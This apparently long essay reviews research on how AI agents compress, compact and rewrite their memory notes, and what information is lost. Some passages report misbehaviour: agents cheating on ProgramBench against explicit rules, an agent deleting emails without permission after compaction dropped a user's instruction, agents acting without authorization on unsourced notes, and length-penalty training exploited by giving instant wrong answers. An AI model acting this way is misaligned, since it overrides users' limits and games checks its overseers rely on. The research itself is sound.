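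Even when a compressed file takes fewer tokens, the model may need extra tokens to make sense of it. Ustynov tested this in April 2026 with server logs of 200 invented events from half an hour at an online shop, including payments, database queries and errors. Ustynov wrote the same events in a readable format, in a structured format with full names between dividers, and in a compressed format with abbreviated codes and a header. A fourth condition added a small program that could decode the compressed file on request.

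Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the same five diagnostic questions in a fresh session for each condition, with its extended thinking switched off.

| | Readable | Structured | Compressed | Compressed with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 8,072 | 7,106 | 6,695 | 6,695 |
| Tokens in the session | 18,900 | 24,000 | 31,600 | 28,300 |
| Time | 1 min 36 s | 5 min 24 s | 7 min | 4 min 5 s |
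| Tool calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 5 to 7 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Answers with high confidence | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Compression shortened the file by 1,377 tokens (17 percent) but added about 12,700 tokens (67 percent) to the session. The decoder offset some of that increase, but the model had to call it several times and once used the wrong command.

The file counts also show that the abbreviations themselves saved few tokens. A readable line averaged 32.68 tokens and a compressed line 32.98. The compressed file was smaller because it had 203 lines instead of 247. This isn't a word-for-word comparison because the lines don't match one for one, probably because the readable format spreads long errors over several lines. Per event, the compressed file used about 33 tokens and the readable one about 40.

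Ustynov's explanation is that the model had to decode the abbreviations before it could use them. It had to work out what `|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds` meant, for example, whereas "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds" needs no decoding. The model's output mentioned "undefined service codes" in the compressed file. Like "fix B", these codes are undefined references, though here the model still answered correctly and the run just cost more.

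The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Ustynov ran only one session per condition, so a repeat could give different results. The structured format kept full names but still used 5,100 more tokens than the readable one. That is 40 percent of the total increase, so abbreviation can't explain all of it. Ustynov also counted the file's tokens with an OpenAI tokenizer but ran the sessions on Claude, which splits text differently. Some of the extra tokens attributed to decoding might instead come from the compressed file taking more tokens on Claude than Ustynov counted.

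Logs are also easier to compress than notes, because the same few events recur hundreds of times and an abbreviation defined once can be used each time. A memory file has fewer repeats, so I expect its abbreviations to save tokens even less often. But agents read a long-lived memory file at the start of every session, so any saving or increase in tokens recurs each time.

### Caveman style

Some users make their agents write tersely on purpose. Caveman is a set of instructions meant to "make agent talk like caveman", for use with Claude Code and similar agents. The agent drops articles and filler words but leaves code unchanged. Caveman's makers advertised a 65 percent saving.

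JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) independently tested Claude Code on the same tasks with and without the Caveman instructions. Forcing Caveman on saved 8.5 percent of output tokens. According to dsebastien's summary of the results, an agent that decides for itself when to use the style saves less. The advertised figure comes from question-and-answer chats, which are mostly prose, whereas a coding agent's output is mostly code and tool calls.

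The quality of the work didn't measurably change. Of 82 tasks, 8 went better with Caveman, 10 went worse and 64 came out the same. This is reassuring about terse replies during a task, when the agent still has the context to understand them. The comparison didn't test whether an agent could understand terse notes in a fresh session.

Caveman also has a command that rewrites memory files in the same style and keeps a backup of the original. According to a post on DEV Community, this saves about 46 percent of input tokens at the start of each session. The project reports savings of 35 to 60 percent on five sample files. However, pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman*, an outside review of the code, found no test of accuracy for any version, so there is no evidence that the shortened files still mean the same thing to a later reader.

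pantheon-org's *Analysis* also compared Caveman's answers with those of a model told only to be terse. Caveman's were about 53 percent shorter, but this estimate was based on character counts. As the upload example shows, the saving in tokens can be much smaller than the saving in characters.

The DEV Community post lists 12 tokens for its seven-word sample of the most extreme setting, "Inline obj prop → new ref → re-render. useMemo." Arrows, hyphens and full stops use tokens too. A milder version of the same advice starts with an extra sentence and spells out "object". Omitting that sentence must account for most of the difference in tokens, since shortening "object" to "obj" can save little or nothing.

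### What limits have done to notes

The best-supported effect of a length limit is that the harness cuts the file and facts are lost. BlitzMetrics' *Why Your Claude Memory File Has A Size Limit*, a post written in the agent's voice on a marketing firm's blog, describes a user's index that had grown to 61.5KB against a limit of about 24KB, so roughly three fifths of it didn't load. At least one of the user's preferences had been missing from the loaded portion for more than 17 days.

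The index had only 133 lines, so the byte limit, not the line limit, truncated it. A cleanup reduced it to 82 lines and 11.8KB and, according to the post, lost no memories. The average line fell from about 460 bytes to about 145, but the totals can't show how much of the reduction came from merging entries, moving details to other files or abbreviating.

The makers recommend moving details into separate files, and Claude Code's memory prompt makes this part of every entry. This keeps the full wording, but in a later session the agent has to notice the pointer and open the file. The instruction also doesn't always work, since BlitzMetrics had lines of 460 bytes, about three times the prompt's limit.

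People who maintain instruction files tend to let them grow and then delete a lot at once. Vaughan's *Catastrophic Remembering* describes a study by Chakrabarti (2026) of 1,867 public code repositories, in which the number of instructions per file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. When someone deleted at least half of a file at once, it grew back to 91.5 percent of its earlier size within ten changes. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people are afraid to remove old instructions because nobody can remember why they are there. In a simulation with 51 rounds of maintenance, recording the reason beside each instruction cut the excess from 211 percent to 1.4 percent.

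Claude Code removes comments of this kind from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so those reasons can stay in the file for maintainers to read without taking up the model's context. The agent sees them only if it opens the file itself.

Other researchers have compressed an agent's rules and measured the effect on its work. *Control Under Compression* (Vaughan, 2026) describes CompressAgent, a study in which agents with badly compressed instructions failed to call tools or dropped safety policies. In *The Compaction Cliff* (Vaughan, 2026), agents passed 34.2 percent of 50 airline customer-service tasks with the full rules, 26.5 percent with a selective method called TypeCompact, and 15.4 percent with a form of truncation. Vaughan treats the first two as a tie because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. In another set of tasks, TypeCompact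 did better than the full rules, apparently because it removed distracting details about past episodes.

None of this evidence shows that a length limit causes an agent to abbreviate. Caveman's users ask for abbreviations, and the tests of compressed rules measure task completion, not wording. None of these studies compares how agents phrase their notes under different limits. The closest evidence is Cognition's observation that Sonnet 4.5 tended to write more summary text in a shorter context window. If tight limits made agents terse, one would expect it to write less.

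## Experiments on notes that are rewritten again and again

Mastra's Reflector and Codex's compaction both work from earlier summaries, so a detail left out of one version can't come back in the next, while a mistake tends to stay. Agents rewrite their notes more often if they compact well before the context window is full, and Tirmazi and colleagues point out that they sometimes do this because models perform less well on very long inputs.

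Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of keeping a given fact each time it rewrites a file. If the model writes each version from the previous one, the fact has a slightly less than even chance of surviving 14 rewrites and about a one-in-five chance of surviving 30. If the model went back to the full record each time, the chance would stay at 95 percent. The 95 percent figure is invented, but real summaries also lose more over time.

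Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents through many compactions on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write software that behaves the same way. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules exist only in the context, so the agent can still see them after repeated compactions only if each summary includes them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

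Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. These differences make the rising average harder to interpret, because only runs with many compactions contribute to its later part. If those runs came mostly from models that drop more rules, the average would rise even if no single run got worse. Some compounding is still hard to avoid, because nothing restores a lost rule.

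The agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat that rule in a summary.

### A file that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

A single rewrite can destroy nearly all of an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps notes containing strategies and code snippets and rewrites all of them at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7 percent. One step later they were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1 percent, lower than the 63.7 percent the agent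 achieved without any accumulated notes.

The researchers call this *context collapse*. They picked this one step to illustrate the problem their own method is meant to solve, so it is good evidence that collapse can happen, but not of how often it does.

They also describe *brevity bias*, a tendency for repeated revision to end in short, generic instructions. Their example comes from earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, where revision kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That sentence is readable and has no abbreviations, but it contains nothing specific to the project. Brevity bias is therefore a form of content drift, because it removes detail. It can add to the effect of an instruction to keep notes short.

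The ACE method stores notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. The model proposes a few new entries, and ordinary code adds them to the rest and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole text. In its developers' own tests, ACE beat other methods by an average of 10.6 percent on agent tasks.

### Lessons that stop helping

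Anyone who looks at the file can spot a collapse to 122 tokens. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by a different group (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports damage that builds up more slowly.

The agents worked on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), AppWorld, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The models included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and several open models. As the agents worked, a model drew general lessons from the records of their attempts and used those lessons to update a memory. Such lessons resemble the advice in Claude Code's auto memory more than they do a progress log.

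The memory usually helped at first and then stopped helping. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked at about step 20 and declined until the test ended at step 100. On WebShop, the success rate was 64 percent with lessons from 8 examples but 20 percent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Agents that received the raw records instead didn't decline this way.

The clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without a memory. The researchers streamed the same puzzles through the memory, with correct solutions available at every update. When GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only 52.6 percent of them by the tenth round. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. So repetition alone did no harm here as long as the model had all the evidence in view. (The paper's abstract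 gives 54 percent as the share of failures, but in the results this is roughly the share that GPT-5.4 still solved.)

Results were similar in ten repeats on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. The set includes only puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. This favors the no-memory condition, because lucky solutions count towards it, but doesn't bias the comparison between the first round and the tenth.

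The decline also appeared when the agent had full control. In another test on the puzzles, a general-purpose coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its memory as it liked:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

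The researchers describe every model as ending at or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above it. Measuring the decline from the best score also exaggerates it somewhat, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Even so, the drops of 22 points for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are large. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

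Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the damage to three faults in the lessons:

- The model combined puzzles that needed different solutions into one lesson.
- It left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the lesson interfered with neighboring tasks.
- When the examples were too alike, its lessons fitted those examples and failed on simple variations.

In one WebShop memory, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that entry raised the success rate. Such an entry can be clearly worded, so someone checking the memory only for unclear wording would leave it in.

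### Rewriting, earlier lessons and deletion

An update can damage a memory in several ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a record into a lesson, write a worse new lesson because it can see a faulty old one, or spoil an old lesson by editing it. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and changed what it could see and do at each update.

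| Update method | Earlier lessons visible | Can rewrite them | Can delete them | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Yes | Apparently | 43.2% |
| Append only | Yes | No | No | 50.0% |
| Append and delete | Yes | No | Yes | 64.0% |
| Append only, earlier lessons hidden | No | No | No | 70.0% |
| Raw records, no lessons | – | – | – | 76.6% |

The two append-only methods differ only in whether GPT-5.4 could see its earlier lessons while it wrote new ones. Hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points. Each new lesson then came directly from the original puzzle, so old errors couldn't influence it. This is the most direct evidence in the study that working from earlier versions does harm, even when the model can't edit them.

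The effect of rewriting is harder to isolate. The researchers call it the most damaging single step, yet switching from the default to append-only gains just 6.8 of the 33.4 points that separate the default from raw records. Append-only probably gains so little because it also removes deletion, and allowing deletion raises the append-only score by 14 points. If the default did permit deletion, as the researchers' description implies, then the comparison that isolates rewriting is between the default and append-and-delete, which scores 20.8 points higher. On that reading, rewriting old lessons and seeing them while writing new ones do about equal harm. The published scores have no error margins, so ranking the two would be unwise.

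Raw records still beat the best lesson-writing method by 6.6 points, because turning a puzzle into a lesson even once lowers the score by that much.

An agent that only adds notes has a different problem, because its old entries go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which append-only memories did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. In the upload example, the note "version 1 of the storage client can't join the pieces" stops being relevant after the upgrade, and someone has to remove it or mark it as old.

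### Stored rules and raw records

Deleting a bad rule doesn't always remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes one way the rule can return. When an agent follows a faulty rule, its actions go into the record of that task, and a model that later draws lessons from the record can write the same rule again, even if the original is gone. The paper reports links between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but presents them as associations, not proof.

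They also compared four kinds of memory in nine settings, testing three open models on each of ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Agents given raw records did better than agents given stored rules in seven of the nine settings, and better than agents given both in seven of the nine. On ScienceWorld, for example, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 20.0 percent of tasks with records alone and 7.2 percent with records and rules. Records and rules had to fit into the same retrieval budget, so the rules may have lowered performance partly by leaving less room for records.

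In the fourth design, the agent kept only the raw records. For each new task, a model could write fresh guidance from them, which the harness discarded afterwards. This beat raw records alone in all nine settings, though in some by only a point or so. Summarizing past work can help an agent, provided each summary is written from the original records and not from an earlier summary. With the hidden-lessons result, this is a good reason to keep original records for as long as the notes that depend on them.

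### User instructions and the sources of claims

A user's standing instructions are especially easy to lose, because the agent can carry on without them. In the first experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a summary and a message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without permission. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, unauthorized deletions occurred in only 13 sessions, so losing the instruction explains much, but not all, of the problem.

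The same researchers then built ConPACT, a larger set of tests. They inserted instructions of this kind into long histories of chat, tool use and online research, compacted each history once, and checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived, but the rate varied widely. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, because the instruction was in the first turn. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting.

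About 90 percent of the instructions survived in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the histories grew towards 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so they had to leave out more of a longer history. Marking an instruction as important helped, but not enough. For one of the better compactors, it raised survival from 24 to 38 percent.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real work. In 44 sessions between people and Claude Code, they identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81 percent of them. Part of the difference from ConPACT may be artificial, because many ConPACT histories join separate conversations together, and a summarizer could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applies. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Wang,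 Zhang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no compactor kept more than 28.6 percent. The studies also used different models, and Salle and colleagues' count of instructions included descriptions of the product itself, which are the easiest kind to keep.

| Kind of instruction in the Claude Code sessions | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
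| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The ban on raising the 60-second limit belongs in the last row. ConPACT's results are consistent with the middle row, because its compactors were worst at keeping instructions about how to reach an answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds each constraint to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. This kept 90 to 95 percent of the constraints, and the model that received them complied in 93 to 96 percent of tests. The researchers tested only single compactions, but the list should survive repeated compaction because the summarizing model never rewrites it.

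Notes can also keep a claim and lose its source. Suppose a stranger comments on the upload project's issue tracker that the 60-second limit can safely go up, and the agent records "the 60-second limit can safely go up". The note is clear and repeats the stranger's words, but a later instance could mistake it for the user's decision. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. They tested seven ways of merging an agent's history into memory, each with seven models, and varied the source of a claim while keeping the claim and the later task the same. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations.

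That count shows how widespread the fault is, not what share of notes it affects. In a further test, agents given such notes, with no label for the source, took unauthorized actions 50.3 percent of the time on average. Removing "according to a commenter" is an obvious way to shorten a note, but this test suggests that doing so can lead agents to take unauthorized actions.

### Where repeated rewriting did little harm

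Compaction often has little effect on task scores. Salle and colleagues varied when it started, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so the number of compactions per run ranged from about one or two to more than fifteen for some models. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later ones. The researchers say scores were stable because the goal of a benchmark task doesn't change and the agent's progress is on disk, so it can reread most of what the summary lost.

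Rewriting can also preserve facts when the notes have a place for them. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from files, databases and documents. After every step, the model rewrote its working notes under set headings for the goal, what it had done, the values it had computed and the evidence for each, and open items. On DataClaw, a set of 492 business questions, most models kept 92 to 100 percent of their computed values after every rewrite.

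Across five benchmarks, compaction changed the average accuracy of each group of models by two points at most. This suggests that the models didn't lose another 8 percent of the values with each rewrite. The lower figure would be worrying if they had, since fewer than half of the values would survive ten rewrites.

Compaction did change how the agents worked. GPT-5.5 made at least 100 model calls in 42 percent of its DataClaw runs with compaction, and in none without it. In one run, it had recorded its answer by the ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. Most of the repeated actions by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 rechecked a value that was still in the notes.

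These agents computed the values themselves and needed them for the answer, whereas an agent can finish its task without remembering a user's prohibition. That difference may explain more of the gap between DataClaw and ProgramBench than the number of rewrites does.

### Short digests with the full record behind them

None of this means that notes have to be long. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of short notes in agents that try to improve a program over many attempts. The agents had 100 attempts at each of 10 machine-learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 problems in speeding up code for graphics processors. The study tested three models, each with a context budget of 32,000 tokens.

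In the baseline, the agent saw the full record of as many recent attempts as would fit, and none of the older ones. With compaction, a model merged older attempts into one running summary. With what the researchers call folding, the model wrote a short digest of each attempt, and the agent could open the full record of any of them.

| | Recent attempts only | Running summary | Separate digests |
|---|---|---|---|
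| Average change in score | – | +0.3% | +8.6% |
| Average context used | 18,400 tokens | 12,100 tokens | 12,100 tokens |
| Later attempts that set a new best score | 10.2% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

The separate digests gave the best result for every model on both sets of tasks. They used no more context than the running summary, so length can't explain the difference. The average prompt contained records of 42 attempts, compared with 6.2 in the baseline. A model wrote each digest from the attempt itself and didn't have to merge it with the others later. But the agent could also open the full records, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from that.

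Access to the full record does not always help. Salle and colleagues had agents save their entire history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason is that a single file with hundreds of thousands of tokens is hard to search, while a list of digests shows the agent which record to open. The agents in the digest experiment also had to choose records to open before every attempt.

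Tam and colleagues also tested ways of managing stored lessons. Deleting lessons that had gone unused for five attempts raised scores by 4.1 percent on average, while merging similar ones raised them by 2.2 percent. Merging sometimes weakened the details of when a lesson applied, a fault that Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found. In both studies, dropping whole entries worked better than rewriting them.

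### Brief notes in place of reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. After each move, the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, but the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages.

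GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI used a harness that kept the model's reasoning and compacted long histories instead of cutting them off, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. According to OpenAI, the model had been working out each game from scratch at every move because it couldn't see the plans and insights behind its earlier moves.

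The brief notes clearly didn't make up for the lost reasoning, but OpenAI changed two settings together and gives no score for either alone, so some of the gain may come from compaction. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since the better settings are those of its own products. The comparison is about reasoning text within a single task, and the brief notes were not meant to be a full record. A memory file that lists what an agent did but not why has a similar weakness.

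### What the experiments count as a loss

Most of these studies score whether the agent completes its task, and the others check whether a particular fact or instruction is still present. Neither kind of score shows much about wording. In ConPACT, a language model judges whether the summary still contains the meaning of an instruction. The judge can see the original instruction, so it could well accept "no 60s bump" as the ban on raising the limit. A later instance with only the summary might not understand that phrase, but the summary would still count as a success.

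The 122 tokens left on AppWorld could be a few plain sentences or several dozen abbreviations, and neither the token count nor the accuracy shows which. Zhang, Lin and colleagues came closest to checking the text itself, by having a model label the lessons from 15 ScienceWorld tasks. A memory updated across all the tasks accumulated overgeneral lessons about 5 times as fast as memories made from one task each, and worthless ones about 20 times as fast. These labels describe whether a lesson is sound, not whether it is abbreviated or refers to something undefined. None of the experiments counted shorthand from one version to the next or had people read the first and last versions.

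## Reinforcement learning that rewards short text

The rewriting experiments mostly used models that had finished training, so changes in the notes came from the task, the prompts and the harness. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so if training favors clipped sentences, the model may keep writing them in later sessions, even when no prompt asks it to be brief.

### A length penalty scored by hand

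A common form of reinforcement learning works by comparison. The model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely. A simple score with a length penalty is:

> score = task result − *w* × number of tokens

The task result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight *w* is the amount subtracted from the reward for each token. In the made-up example below, the upload agent works out how many 5 MB pieces it needs for a 120 MB file. Each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, and *w* is 0.01. A real weight would be much smaller, because real reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

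| Output | Tokens | Task result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is 120 MB and each piece holds 5 MB, so it needs 120 divided by 5, which is 24 pieces. | 25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| File 120 MB, piece 5 MB, so 24 pieces | 11 | 1 | 0.89 |

The average score is 0.82. The full sentence scores 0.07 below it and the clipped version 0.07 above, so training makes the clipped version more likely. Without the penalty, both would score 1 and training would favor neither.

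If dropping *k* tokens lowers the model's chance of a correct answer by *d*, its score changes by *wk* − *d* on average. Dropping "the" hardly affects the answer, so *d* is close to zero and the score goes up. Dropping "5 MB" adds 0.02 to the score but may lose the whole point for a correct answer. The penalty therefore favors dropping any word the model can do without, even if a human reader would need it.

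Since the penalty counts tokens, it doesn't favor spellings such as "uplds", which can take more tokens than the full word. Skipping a check or stopping sooner reduces the penalty, and can save far more tokens than dropping articles. A drop in length alone therefore doesn't show that the style has changed.

### A telegraphic style that came and went

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of style in models' reasoning text. Its length penalty is more selective than the simple formula because it applies only to problems that the model solves in all of its current attempts. Attempts up to the median length keep their full score, and beyond that the penalty rises linearly to one point for the longest attempt.

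Suppose the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, with a median length of 10,000 tokens and a longest attempt of 14,000. An attempt of 9,000 tokens scores 1, one of 12,000 scores 0.5, and the longest scores 0. If any of the eight attempts is wrong, none is penalized. The median comes from the model's latest attempts, so the target falls as its attempts get shorter.

Training has three phases. The first scores only correctness, the second adds the penalty, and the third removes it. The researchers ran this cycle once on MiMo-7B-RL and twice on Qwen3-30B-A3B, both reasoning models, and tracked results on competition mathematics.

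| Model | Phase | Training steps | Length compared with the start | Accuracy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | First compression | 15 | −21% | Less than 1 point lower |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy | 145 | −10% | Recovered |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Second compression, then accuracy | 10, then 280 | −3% | More than 1 point higher |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Compression | 20 | −16% | Stable |
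| MiMo-7B-RL | Accuracy | 90 | −3% | About 1 point higher |

The paper's main claim, that responses become 20 to 40 percent shorter with comparable or higher accuracy, describes a model at the end of compression. In a longer compression run on MiMo-7B-RL, responses were 18.8 percent shorter and accuracy was 0.3 points lower after 170 steps. After 385 steps, responses were 37.5 percent shorter and accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In the full cycles, most of the length returned after the penalty was removed.

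Outputs also became shorter on tasks outside the training set. A model trained only on mathematics wrote 31.8 percent less on coding problems, 33.4 percent less on general knowledge and 22.8 percent less on tests of following instructions. Accuracy changed little except on coding, where it rose 3.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute that gain to answers that had previously overrun the length limit.

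During compression, Qwen3-30B-A3B began writing in what the researchers call a "telegraphic" style. One of their two examples is "cosine even, sine odd", which leaves out the verbs and articles. The other mixes a formula with scraps of English and ends in "same as before". That phrase is harmless in reasoning text, but it would be useless in a memory file without the text it refers to. In the accuracy phase the model largely went back to ordinary language, and the same thing happened in the second cycle.

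The timing is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because twice in the same model the style appeared when the penalty came on and mostly disappeared when it went off. The measurement of the style is weak. Li and colleagues describe it in a few sentences of a case study, with those two fragments as examples. They don't count missing articles or incomplete sentences, say how many outputs they read, or report ratings by readers. They describe the style only in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

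The word "but" became rarer during compression, both in total and as a share of all tokens, and more common again afterwards. The share matters because the total would fall in any shorter text. Counting "the" would have been a better test of telegraphic style. Models often use "but" to introduce a second thought, so the model may have been rechecking itself less, with its grammar unchanged.

### What happens when the penalty is too strong

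When Li and colleagues let compression run too long, every model they tried ended up giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning, rather than writing ever denser shorthand. They explain this as a loophole. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, the attempts all score the same and the length penalty never applies, so training doesn't discourage them. Training does discourage long correct answers to problems the model always solves, because those answers score below average.

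*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the shortest correct solution the model has produced for each problem. A correct answer within 10 percent of that length scores 1, a longer correct answer scores 0.5, and a wrong answer scores 0. If the record is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,050 tokens scores 1 and one of 3,000 scores 0.5. One unusually short solution sets the standard for the rest of training, so if it was short because it was clipped, the score keeps encouraging the model to clip.

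On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this training cut Qwen3-8B's average answer from 5,315 tokens to 756, while accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.2 percent. Dropping articles and verbs could hardly make a text seven times shorter, so most of the reduction must come from whole steps that the model no longer writes out. When Bian and colleagues gave no credit for long correct answers, a smaller model averaged 314 tokens on the same problems, and its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 43.6 percent.

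Li and colleagues also applied their penalty to a coding agent built on MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger model. The agent's runs fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 and from 96 rounds to 46, and the share of software problems it solved fell from 72.1 to 70.3 percent. The agent took fewer rounds and also wrote less in each one, about 740 tokens instead of 1,090. The paper doesn't describe the wording of the shortened text or any notes that the agent kept.

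### Training an agent to write its own memory

Memory training usually has no per-token penalty. Some methods set a *hard cap*, which cuts off or rejects text beyond a fixed size. A note of 200 tokens and one of 1,000 then get the same reward, as long as both fit and the answer is right. Under a cap, dropping words increases the reward only if it makes room for something the agent later needs, and deleting an irrelevant entry makes room too. Other methods reward only task success.

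In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined a cap on memory length with a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about documents too long for the context window. At each step, the model reads the question, its current memory and the next 5,000 tokens of the document, then replaces its memory with a new one of at most 1,024 tokens. After the last piece of the document, the model answers from the memory alone.

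The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets 1 or 0 for its final answer, with no separate score for its memories. If 12 are right, the average is 0.75, so training gives every token of every memory a credit of +0.25 in the successful attempts and −0.75 in the failed ones. In a failed attempt, a memory that lost the decisive fact gets the same −0.75 as the earlier memories that still contained it. Training also includes a small penalty for moving away from the original model's choice of words, which gives some protection against wording drift.

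This worked well for remembering facts. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 80.5 percent of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1 percent with documents of 3.5 million tokens. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure lost much more accuracy as the documents grew.

The memories that Yu and colleagues print from trained models are mostly in complete, rather wordy sentences. For a question about where a film director is based, one memory includes the detail that she "has published a novel a year since 2000". Others repeat that the latest part of the document contained nothing relevant. Many of the sentences seem to come almost directly from the document, which may explain their ordinary grammar. Yu and colleagues don't compare the wording with the untrained model's.

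One of their failures shows the effect of the cap. The model had to find where a singer's former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, has its headquarters. The memory had filled up with details of unrelated companies. The model found the right answer, Mumbai, but when it moved the entry to the end of the memory, the cap cut the text off before the city. Further up was the sentence "The company's corporate headquarters is in Faridabad, Haryana, India", which the model took to be about Tata, so it answered wrongly. Yu and colleagues blame the lack of space, which is fair, but the sentence, though written in good English, also didn't identify the company.

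The memory cap may not have been very restrictive in most cases. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 percent on a set of document questions with 1,024 tokens of memory and 48.5 percent with 4,096. The model with the larger memory also read the document in smaller pieces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory size, but it gives no sign that 1,024 tokens were too few.

*MEM1* (2025) trains an agent to keep its reasoning and memory in one combined state, which greatly reduces memory use. A clipped style in the reasoning would therefore also appear in the memory. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), the agent keeps its complete history and can search it. A single score for the whole episode trains its actions, summaries and searches. An undefined label should do less damage in this system because the agent can search for where it first used the label.

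### Notes written by a trained agent

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied notes that most closely resemble the memory files of ordinary coding agents. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on shopping, software repair, web research and machine-learning tasks. When the context filled up or one stage of a task ended, the harness prompted the agent to write a file called CONTINUATION.md, of no more than 8,192 bytes, and then cleared the message history. The agent had to open the file to recover its contents. It could also keep other memory files, so it could get around the cap without abbreviating.

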